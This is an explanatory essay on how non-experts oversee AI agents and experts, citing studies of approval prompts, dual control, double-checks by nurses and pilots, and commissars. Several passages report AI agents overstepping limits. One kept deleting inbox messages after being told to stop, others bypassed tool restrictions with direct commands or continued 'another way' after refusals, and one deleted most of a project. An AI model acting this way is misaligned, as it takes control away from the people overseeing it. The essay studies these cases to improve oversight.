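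### Do technical users do better?

Technical skill doesn't seem to guarantee careful approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

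The developers reported these habits themselves, and quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar and low-risk. It is harder to defend when an agent requests permission to read passwords or other sensitive files, yet 21% said they often approved such requests without close review.

Practitioners do have an advantage in knowing which requests deserve attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrative control. They were also more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment, where mistakes do less damage. But Yan's lay participants also drew distinctions, at least when the descriptions were in plain English. Among those asked to approve actions one by one, 88% allowed the call to the airport and only 21%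 allowed the public post.

The two groups didn't receive the same requests, so we can't tell which would catch more overreach. The lay participants answered a handful of clear prompts once, while the practitioners described habits they had formed over months of answering unclear ones.

Experienced users may also be shifting their attention from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a February 2026 Anthropic analysis of millions of Claude Code sessions, which found that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In the paper's own survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34%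 had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

A non-expert can do this only when she understands what she is watching. A traveller would notice an assistant searching for flights to the wrong city, but the casework manager would not notice a coding agent going wrong until the results appeared. If she stopped answering prompts, she would have little other means of overseeing the agent.

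### When acceptable steps add up

Even a careful reader of clear prompts can approve steps that add up to something she would have refused, because each prompt covers only one step. Suppose the manager tells an agent to send an outside auditor monthly totals and nothing else. The agent asks to copy individual applicants' records into a report, which is routine inside the office. Later it asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Neither request looks wrong, but together they send the auditor the individual records she wanted to keep private.

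Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help people recognise such cases. They split 80 volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt, and each volunteer decided on 12 requests. Half the requests would have broken the user's original instructions. In two-thirds of those, the problem was visible only when the request was considered together with earlier steps.

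| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

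Between the first prompt and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points, while approvals of legitimate ones fell by only six. The better prompts made people more cautious and also better at telling the two kinds of request apart, an ability measured by d′, which rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether putting the consequence into words also helped is less certain. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

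If the agent writes the statement, the overseer is relying on the agent's own account of what it did. Hossain and colleagues instead used a separate program that records each action and tracks which files the agent made from which others. In a test without human participants, this program recognised 89% of 120 violations. Automation bias could lead people to trust a wrong statement, and Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers would notice one. Still, for a non-expert, a plain statement with a link to the supporting records is considerably better than a command, and it took less time to use than the log.

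### Would fewer prompts help?

If people have limited attention, asking them about fewer actions should leave more attention for the ones that matter. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled this idea in a simulation with 125 actions by a coding agent. In one version, the simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to judge every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it had to judge only 64% of the actions.

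This test used no human reviewers, and its result follows from the assumption about fatigue. Turan acknowledges this and leaves measuring real people's fatigue to future work. The simulation does show that someone could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one, which makes the harmful one more likely to pass.

Yan's experiment, the closest test with real people, gives little support to the idea that fewer prompts make people more attentive. Automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still referred every case of overreach to the participant, but participants in this group blocked slightly less overreach than participants who received all 18. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't show that the number is unimportant for someone who faces hundreds. It suggests that reducing the number isn't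 enough if people are inclined to approve the requests that remain.

Reasonable people may also disagree about which prompts to drop. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. An office could avoid much of this disagreement by deciding based on whether staff can undo an action, which is easier to establish than how risky it is.

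### Limits enforced by software

Software limits don't depend on anyone's attention, as long as something other than the agent enforces them. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. An agent may not follow its instructions, but a program that sits between the agent and the inbox can still block the deletion.

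A limit also has to cover the result, because an agent can often reach the same result in several ways. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports of agents bypassing a restriction on their built-in tools by running commands directly on the computer. If an office bans the usual command for deleting files, an agent can still delete them with a line of Python. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. An overseer who refuses a request to open a password file may mean that the agent shouldn't use the passwords at all, but with most prompts she can refuse only that one action.

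Software limits have performed better in tests than most changes to prompts. Hossain and colleagues let their tracking program block any action that it classified as a violation or couldn't assess. With one AI agent, unauthorised actions went ahead in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52. The agent still completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, compared with 104 before. These were scripted scenarios in which the program usually had complete records. With incomplete records, it blocked many more legitimate tasks.

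Plain-language rules are harder to enforce. Yan built a program that used an AI model to sort agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that one rule could cover every tool in a category. The program failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. It relied on the tool makers' own descriptions, and Yan did not test it against deliberately misleading ones.

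People switch off limits that are too strict. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Limits that are too loose let an agent change more than it was asked to. One of the practitioners gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. The manager could reduce both problems by having the engineer give the agent access to only the files each task needs and remove that access when the task is finished.

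### Actions that can be undone

If staff can undo an action, the agent may not need permission in advance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also saves a copy after each command so the agent can return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

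Reviewing one list of changes at the end suits a non-expert better than answering a stream of prompts, because she doesn't have to predict the effect of each command. But the chance to reject a bad change is useful only if she recognises it, so the list would have to describe the changes in terms she understands. The test results provide little evidence of how well people would recognise bad changes.

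Some actions, such as reading a password or sending an email, can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues' file system therefore still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. In their collection of reports, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved data or secrets that the user could not recover. Prompts are best kept for irreversible actions, with a plain statement of what will happen.

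### Planted requests

Bad requests were common in both experiments with human participants. They made up 7 of 18 actions in Yan's experiment and half of all requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. An overseer in an ordinary office might see one bad request in several hundred, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are that rare. The office could mix in fake bad requests, as with the planted errors in casework, and count how many the overseer catches.

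Planted requests might also make the overseer more attentive by making bad requests less rare, but neither experiment varied how common bad requests were. Planting requests would add prompts to a job that may already have too many. Mitchell and colleagues propose other ways to protect attention, such as rotating overseers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue.

The fake requests would need to be ones the casework manager could recognise as wrong if she read them properly. If the prompts show only commands, she will fail the test however hard she concentrates, so the office should rewrite the prompts before testing her.

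## Does requiring two people make a check safer?

An office that doubts whether one overseer catches enough problems can use dual control, a rule that an action needs the consent of two people. In the benefits office, for example, a new version of the software might go live only after the engineer and the casework manager have each entered their own password.

A two-person rule can serve three purposes. The second person may catch a mistake the first missed. She may prevent the first from abusing his power, since he would have to recruit or deceive her. The two can also share responsibility for a hard decision.

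A non-expert second person can prevent some kinds of abuse, but she will catch almost no technical mistakes. She can't catch a mistake unless she can recognise it, whereas to prevent abuse she mainly has to be independent of the person she is watching and hard to bribe, bully or fool. That is why some armies have had commissars countersign the orders of commanders who knew far more about fighting. The casework manager doesn't need to know any code to stop the engineer from secretly installing a version at night, because he needs her password to install it. But she probably wouldn't notice if he hid a monthly payment to his brother in a version she had agreed to install.

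### When two checks are better than one

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the second checker instead copies the first one's verdict half the time and checks independently the other half, the pair misses 20% of faults in the first case and 4% in the second, which averages 12%. If the second checker can't recognise the faults at all, the pair misses 20%, the same as the first checker alone.

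The chance that a fault gets past both people is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses a fault the first has missed. A second checker who catches 80% of all faults adds nothing if the first already catches the same 80%. Goldman makes the same point about experts who repeat each other.

A second checker also affects how many good versions the office blocks. Suppose each checker wrongly blocks 10% of good versions, and either can stop a release.

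| Second checker | Faults that get past both | Sound versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Checks independently | 4% | 19% |
| Copies the first checker half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Can't recognise the faults and approves everything | 20% | 10% |

Keeping the checkers apart prevents copying but doesn't guarantee that their misses are independent. Suppose half the faults are easy, so that each checker misses only 5% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 35%. Each checker misses 20% of all faults, but both miss about 6%, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent, because the hard faults are hard for both.

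A second checker may also make the first less careful. Suppose one careful person working alone misses 20% of faults, but two people working together each miss 45% because they expect the other to look. Even if their checks are independent, the pair misses about 20% of faults, no better than the one careful person.

### The nuclear two-person rule

The United States uses dual control for its nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, last amended in 2021) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with one, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Each person must be able to spot "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" during the work and must understand the applicable safety and security requirements.

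The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires two-person teams so that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure, which covers both honest mistakes and abuse. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where nobody may work alone, and must report a violation whenever a lone person in one has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if he did nothing. Each team member must be trained, certified as personally reliable and able to detect a wrong act promptly, and the team must stop such an act immediately. Someone without these qualifications may enter to do a specific task only if a qualified two-person team escorts them.

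Under these rules, a person who couldn't follow the task would not count as one of the two, so the casework manager would not qualify in a missile silo. The rules require competence for preventing abuse as well as for catching mistakes. This makes sense because a guard who can't tell an authorised step from an unauthorised one is easy to fool.

However, members of a two-person team don't need to be experts in nuclear weapons. Crews follow technical procedures that spell out each operation, so a team member can notice a departure from the written steps without understanding the physics of a warhead. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) even bars people with access to "Sigma 14" information, which concerns how someone might deliberately set off a nuclear weapon without authority, from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. Although this information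 might help a team member recognise sabotage, it would also help him commit it.

The benefits office could borrow this approach by writing down every step of a release, including testing the final version, making a backup, comparing the fingerprints and installing the software. After some training, the manager could notice if the engineer skipped or added a step. She would then be a competent second person for the procedure, although not for the code.

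These documents set requirements and don't report how often two-person teams catch mistakes or prevent abuse. The rule is also used alongside other safeguards, such as coded locks on the weapons and seals that show tampering. In the Air Force, the people who store the seals don't install them. The decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't require a second person, because the President has sole authority over it.

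### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide better evidence on catching mistakes, because researchers can watch nurses and count the errors. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine, such as insulin or chemotherapy, before one of them gives it to the patient. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on whether this works. They found 13 studies with relevant data, but only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses carried out the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

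The largest trial, from 1992, covered more than 129,000 doses on three hospital wards. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a difference of about one error in 1,200 doses. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. A later study in a Finnish hospital, where observers watched the nurses, found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses checked. But the nurses chose when to double-check, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

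The review also describes a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. With a single check, 9% caught the wrong dose and 54% caught the wrong drug. With a double check, 100% caught the wrong drug, but still only 33% caught the wrong dose. Two nurses working independently, each catching errors at the single-check rate, would together have caught about 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong drugs. The double-checking pairs did better than that, which suggests that something besides the second check helped them. It may have been the drug they were giving, since the double-checking group gave insulin and the other group gave a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin. The groups were small, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

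Most of this research doesn't show what an independent second check can do. A double check is "primed" when one nurse tells the other what to expect, for instance by asking her to confirm that the syringe holds five millilitres. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished primed checks from independent ones. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) made this distinction in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Most nurses followed the rule to double-check, but the second check was rarely independent. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with single checks, as would be expected if the second nurse mostly sees what the first has told her to see.

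When the rules didn't require a double check but nurses did one anyway, errors were less likely and less serious. Perhaps these nurses asked for help because something worried them, which gave the second nurse a specific question to answer, or perhaps nurses who ask for help are more careful in general. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations, but the finding is a reason to let staff request a second check whenever they have doubts, in addition to requiring one for the riskiest decisions.

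Nurses may also skip the part of the check that needs the most thought. In one of the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses in a British children's hospital double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Nurses can also miss an error in a step they do check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could have stopped before the patient received the drug, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of them, the nurses double-checked the step containing the error but didn't notice it.

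A second nurse would be more likely to catch a wrong dose if she calculated it herself before seeing her colleague's figure, but the paperwork won't show whether she did. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a double check recorded as complete was not necessarily independent or attentive. Two signatures on a release form have the same weakness.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, agrees in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that good studies are scarce, but argues that hospitals should keep using independent double checks selectively. That is reasonable, since most of the disappointing results concern checks that were not independent or were not shown to be, though a hospital that relies on primed checks can't claim the benefits of independent ones. Koyama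 and colleagues also acknowledge that double checks might prevent rare catastrophes, an effect that studies of ordinary errors are unlikely to detect.

### Rank in the cockpit

An airliner normally has two qualified pilots. One flies while the other monitors the flight and is supposed to speak up when something is wrong. Both know how to fly, so when the monitoring pilot fails to correct an error, the reason is seldom a lack of basic expertise.

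Dismukes and Berman's *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010) reports on 60 ordinary airline flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crews and recorded 899 deviations from their airlines' procedures. Someone corrected only 18% of them. The pilot responsible for the deviation made 17% of those corrections, and the other pilot made 63%. Most of the rest came from other people, such as air traffic controllers.

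Berman recorded even trivial departures from procedure, so the 18% figure shouldn't be taken as the share of dangerous errors that pilots catch. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the departures had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. The pilots also followed procedure in the vast majority of cases. Two earlier studies found that crews dealt with 36% of errors on airline flights and 63% in a simulator.

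Some serious deviations still went uncorrected. Eleven flights had an unstabilised approach, in which the aircraft's speed, path or settings are outside the limits for a safe landing. If the approach is still unstabilised at a fixed height of 500 or 1,000 feet, depending on the airline, the pilots must abandon the landing. Nine flights were still unstabilised at that height, and eight of them continued to land. All eight stabilised before touching down, one of them only at 200 feet. These eight crews continued even though they had the expertise, a clear limit and a duty to speak up.

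Rank seems to affect who gets corrected. Captains monitoring a first officer who was flying corrected 27.9% of the first officer's departures from procedure, while first officers monitoring a captain who was flying corrected only 12.1% of the captain's. It's unclear from the observations whether first officers noticed fewer problems or noticed them and kept quiet. Dismukes and Berman suggest that one reason to keep quiet is that repeatedly pointing out minor slips may make the cockpit tense. Koyama and colleagues describe a similar problem in hospitals, where a junior nurse may not correct a senior one.

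Technical knowledge could have the same effect as rank. Even if the casework manager is senior to the engineer, she may hesitate to challenge him about software, especially if he has made her feel foolish before. She might find it easier to object if the office had agreed in advance which results stop a release, such as any change in benefits for households the new rule doesn't cover. She would then be applying the office's limit instead of questioning his competence. But since pilots sometimes continue past clear limits, the office should also have the release software enforce this one.

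Accident statistics can make monitoring look worse than it is. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1994 study by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. The study found that inadequate monitoring or challenging played a role in 84% of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years. Better monitoring might therefore prevent many accidents, but the figure doesn't measure how often monitoring fails, because it mostly leaves out flights on which a pilot caught a colleague's error in time.

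Pilots in the study who were flying together for the first time departed from procedure about 22 times per flight, compared with 14 for other crews. Only eight flights had new pairs, so the difference may be partly luck. If it is real, an office that rotates its checkers to stop them from colluding or growing too trusting may see more mistakes while each new pair learns to work together.

### Two people checking an AI's identification

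*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act bars an organisation from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd with photographs on a list.

Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement, but only if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption could cover many of the cases where a mistake does the most damage, such as a false match that leads to an arrest. The other oversight requirements in Article 14, including the ability to override the system, still apply.

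Someone who can't explain how a face-recognition system works might still qualify as one of the two people. They mainly have to decide whether two pictures show the same person, which takes skill at comparing faces and some knowledge of the system's typical mistakes. In this respect, the Act's "necessary competence" is like the nuclear rule, which requires people to understand the task but not everything about the technology.

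Independence is harder to achieve. The Article requires the two people to check "separately", but doesn't specify whether the second may know the first one's verdict. Even if he doesn't, both know that the system reported a match, so automation bias could affect them both. The same misleading evidence could also fool them both, because a system that searches a million photographs for the closest face will sometimes pick a stranger who looks very much like the person in the crowd.

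The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a second reviewer might help. When the AI was wrong, physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 66% of cases. If two physicians erred independently at that rate, both would be wrong in about 44% of those cases. The real figure would probably be higher, because a colleague with the same training might well lack the same knowledge.

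That calculation still needs to be tested with real pairs. The studies of nurses and pilots didn't involve checking an AI's output, and Berger and colleagues only simulated their procedure with a second person. An organisation that has to comply with Article 14(5) could run its own test by giving pairs of reviewers a mixture of true and false matches. It could also hide the system's confidence score and the other reviewer's verdict from half the pairs, to see whether they catch more false matches.

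### What each signature covers

Dual control in the benefits office pairs an engineer with a manager, who have different expertise. Suppose half the faults in new versions concern benefit amounts and half concern security. The engineer misses 20% of both kinds. The manager misses 20% of the benefit faults and all the security faults. If their checks are independent, only 4% of the benefit faults get past both of them, but 20% of the security faults do. The overall miss rate of 12% doesn't show that the manager's approval adds nothing to security.

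Her signature could even make security worse. If the engineer takes less care because somebody else also has to approve the release, and so misses 30% of security faults, applicants' records are at greater risk than when he worked alone. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists this spreading of responsibility among the known problems with double-checking, along with extra work and vulnerability to interruptions.

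Sharing responsibility can make mistakes harder to catch. Two people can reasonably share a difficult judgement, such as whether to release a version with a known minor fault because the old one is underpaying disabled applicants. The engineer can explain the fault, and the manager can judge how a delay would affect the applicants. But if both sign a form marked only "approved", each can assume that the other has checked the difficult parts.

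The form could instead have each person sign for the specific checks they did. The manager might confirm that she calculated 30 benefit amounts before seeing the software's figures, and that the two sets matched. The engineer might confirm that he tried to open an applicant's file from an unauthorised computer and failed. A second engineer should repeat the security check without seeing the first one's results. If she also misses 20% of security faults, and her misses are independent of his, they would both miss only 4%. The manager's password is still worth keeping because it stops either engineer from releasing software without telling her.

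## When does the power to block count without expertise?

The casework manager can withhold her password, but that gives her only limited say over what the engineers release, because she depends on them to tell her what each release contains. The sociologist Max Weber described politicians' similar difficulty with civil servants in *From Max Weber* (1946), an English collection of his essays. He wrote that a political master facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing experts. He thought this was true of monarchs, elected presidents and parliaments, and that officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

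### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turned Weber's observation into a mathematical model. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and they want roughly the same things, she usually does better by accepting his proposal.

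In the model, an overseer and an operator can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone studies them. Each project is worth one amount to the overseer and another to the operator, and doing nothing is worth zero to both. At least one project is so bad that neither would choose at random. Anyone who studies the projects learns either everything about their value or nothing. The overseer learns everything with probability E, and the operator does with probability e.

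If the overseer succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the operator succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither does, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her research, the overseer can expect to gain

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value to her of her favourite project. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of B that she gets on average from the operator's favourite, so it is higher when their interests are closer.

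Suppose the overseer is informed with probability 0.1 and the operator with probability 0.8. The overseer's judgement decides 10% of cases. In another 72% (0.9 × 0.8), only the operator is informed and his proposal goes ahead. In the remaining 18%, neither knows enough to act.

Even the 10% overstates how often her formal authority matters. In a fifth of those cases, the operator has learned nothing, so he would follow her suggestion even if the decision were his. In the remaining 8% of all cases, both are informed, and her right to overrule him matters only when they disagree. If they favour the same project 60% of the time, her authority changes the outcome in about 3% of all cases, assuming they would do the same amount of research whoever had the final say.

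The benefits office manager always knows something about benefit amounts, whereas the model's overseer knows everything or nothing. The overseer can also choose a different project herself, while the manager can only refuse a release and wait for another. But the model's most important assumption is that an uninformed overseer always expects the operator's proposal to be better for her than doing nothing, so she never refuses.

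### When a refusal changes the proposal

Aghion and Tirole drop this assumption in a footnote. Suppose one of the projects the operator might propose would harm the overseer, and he can prove to her which ones would not. She can then refuse everything until he rules out the harmful one. He still chooses his favourite among the rest, but her power to block has limited his choice, even though she knows nothing about the projects herself.

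The manager's threat to block a release works only if refusing is better for her than approving without proof. Suppose a sound release is worth 1 to applicants, a faulty one −5, and keeping the old software 0. If 10% of unproven releases are faulty, approving one is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so the engineer can expect the manager to give in when the deadline comes. If 30% are faulty, approving one is worth 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 on average, so her threat is credible.

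When proof is easy to produce, a refusal can be credible even if faults are rare. If an engineer with a sound release could produce the test record in five minutes, the manager has good reason to suspect a release that arrives without one. The 10% figure no longer applies to that release, because most sound releases come with records. The office can also commit her in advance to refusing by having the release software reject any version without a matching record.

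The manager has to be able to check the proof. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other person can verify it immediately and at no cost, and "soft" if she can't verify it at all. A matching fingerprint on a test record is close to hard information. An engineer's assurance that the database is secure is soft, and the manager gains nothing by withholding approval until he repeats it.

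### Effort and candour

The right to overrule someone can also affect how hard he works. In the model, the operator benefits from finding his favourite project only if the overseer doesn't replace it with hers. If her chance of being informed rises from 10% to 50%, the expected benefit of finding it falls from 90% to 50% of the project's value to him. An engineer who expects the manager to overrule his designs may stop looking for better ones.

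Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring for conduct that both people already know is wrong, such as embezzlement, where closer checking improves behaviour. The manager is therefore less likely to discourage the engineer by refusing releases with missing tests than by refusing designs she dislikes.

An operator may also hide information from an overseer who can overrule him. In the model, he can choose early on whether to share information that would make the projects easier for her to study. If he has an 80% chance of being informed, he shares it only if her favourite project is worth, on average, more than 80% as much to him as his own. An operator with the final say gains from keeping her informed, because she might find a good project when he finds none. So if their interests differ greatly, an overseer with the power to block but no right to information may learn less than she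 would as an adviser.

### Nurses who could stop doctors

In December 2001, a surgical intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital gave nurses the power to stop doctors who were inserting a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004, *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit*). Bacteria that enter with the catheter can cause a fatal infection. During the procedure, a nurse used a checklist to record whether the doctor followed the rules for preventing infection, such as washing his hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular disinfectant. She could see whether he had washed his hands without knowing how to insert a catheter.

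For the first two weeks, the nurses only watched, without the doctors' knowledge. The doctors broke at least one rule in 38% of 26 procedures. The unit then told the doctors about the checklist and allowed nurses to stop any procedure that wasn't an emergency. Over the next month, nurses stepped in during 12 of 38 procedures, or 32%. The numbers are small, but doctors seem to have broken the rules almost as often when they knew a nurse was watching, so the nurses' power to intervene mattered.

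If a doctor ignored the nurse, the nurse was to page the senior physician responsible for the unit. Nurses said they felt more comfortable intervening because the unit had made clear it expected them to.

The unit allowed blocks on only some decisions about catheters. Removing a catheter as soon as possible is one of the best ways to prevent infection, but deciding whether a patient still needs one is too complex to reduce to a rule, so the team asked every day whether any catheters could come out. Similarly, the casework manager could block a release that has no usable backup, but could only ask whether the engineer could have found a simpler design.

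### How much did the checklist achieve?

In the Johns Hopkins unit, infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter) in early 1998 to none in late 2002. They also fell in a comparison unit, from 5.7 to 1.6. The nurses' power to stop procedures was the last of five changes, after staff training, a cart with all the necessary supplies, the daily question about removal and the checklist. The overall fall therefore doesn't show how much that power contributed.

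Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, then tried a similar package in 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan. Staff received training, supplies, a checklist and regular reports of their infection rates, and they stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Adjusted for differences between hospitals, the reduction was 66%.

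The Michigan units all wanted the programme and chose when to start, so there was no randomised comparison group. Pronovost and colleagues also didn't observe whether staff followed the checklist, and couldn't separate the effects of its parts. Infection-control staff independent of the units counted the infections, which makes it less likely that the units made their own results look better than they were.

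A later programme in England tested the approach more strictly. It lasted two years, and units joined in stages, which let researchers compare those already taking part with those still waiting (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2012, *Matching Michigan*). *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports a final infection rate of 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days in 215 adult units, almost the same as in Michigan. But infections fell just as fast in the units that were still waiting, and so did infections caught outside intensive care, where the programme did not operate.

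The English results don't show that the checks were useless. The government had made the same practices official policy in 2007, two years before the programme began, so the waiting units may already have been adopting them. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 participating units and found that one had transformed its practices, five had strengthened existing efforts and 11 had changed little. They also cite a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend.

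The whole package therefore probably prevents infections where staff aren't already following the rules. None of these studies tested the power to stop a doctor separately from the rest of the package. The best evidence that this power matters is still the month at Johns Hopkins when nurses used it in a third of procedures.

### Commissars in the Red Army

The Bolsheviks gave overseers a much harder task. When they built the Red Army in 1918, they had few experienced commanders of their own, so they recruited tens of thousands of former tsarist officers. Because they did not trust these officers, they paired commanders with commissars, political overseers who often had little military training. An order was valid only if the commissar countersigned it.

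Under the April 1918 instructions of Leon Trotsky, who ran the army, a commissar who signed an operational order vouched only that it had no counter-revolutionary purpose. If he merely thought the order was bad tactics, he had to let it through and report his objection to his superiors.

Under this division of labour, commissars still needed some of the military knowledge they lacked, because it is hard to tell from an order whether the commander is loyal. A retreat, for example, might be treason or good sense. The division otherwise seems sensible, since commissars knew more about politics than about war.

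Most of the specialists served the new government through the civil war, though some defected. Commissars may have helped keep them loyal, but the Bolsheviks also threatened to punish the families of officers who changed sides, so it is hard to say how much the countersignature achieved. It didn't prevent every betrayal. Mikhail Muravyov, who commanded the Eastern Front, mutinied in July 1918 even though commissars sat with him on the council that ran the front.

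Trotsky also held commissars responsible for more than loyalty. In August 1918 he warned that if a unit retreated without orders, its commissar would be shot first and its commander second. A commissar who could be shot for a retreat had a strong reason to interfere in tactics, even if his instructions didn't allow it.

Soviet leaders kept changing their minds about dual command. In 1925, when more commanders belonged to the Communist Party, they began to replace it with single command, under which one officer decides. They restored dual command in 1937, during Stalin's purge of the officer corps, and abolished it in August 1940, after the army had performed badly against Finland. They brought it back in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion, and abolished it for the last time in October 1942. Historians commonly explain that the leadership turned to commissars when it feared disloyalty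 or collapse, and to single command when it wanted faster decisions and one person to answer for them.

The harm to military effectiveness is hard to measure. The army won at Stalingrad soon after the final change, but by then it also had more experience and better equipment. Timothy Colton, in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979), argued that Soviet political officers cooperated with commanders far more than their reputation as watchdogs suggests. Both had reason to cooperate, since they answered for the same unit's performance, but an overseer who shares the operator's interests is less likely to block him.

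### Criteria, information and time

The nurses and the commissars could both stop someone with more technical knowledge, but under very different conditions.

| | Nurse at Johns Hopkins | Red Army commissar |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer judged | Whether the doctor followed the listed steps | Whether an order had a disloyal purpose |
| What the overseer could see | The whole procedure | The order, but not necessarily the real reason for it |
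| Time available | The length of the procedure | Sometimes only as long as the fighting allowed |
| Support | The senior physician | The Party, which might also punish him |
| If the overseer did nothing | The procedure continued | The order was invalid |

The casework manager needs a criterion as clear as the nurse's. The limit on benefit changes outside the new rule is clear enough, but she can't apply "refuse if the software is unsafe" because she can't judge whether the software is safe. Even a clear criterion doesn't cover every problem. A doctor who follows every hygiene rule can still puncture a lung, and the checklist would give the nurse no reason to stop him.

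The manager also needs a right to information, because an engineer who fears she will refuse has a reason to tell her less. Weber wanted the German parliament to have the power to investigate the administration, if necessary by questioning officials under oath, so that they could not keep it ignorant. The manager could have her own login to the test records so that she doesn't have to ask the engineer for them.

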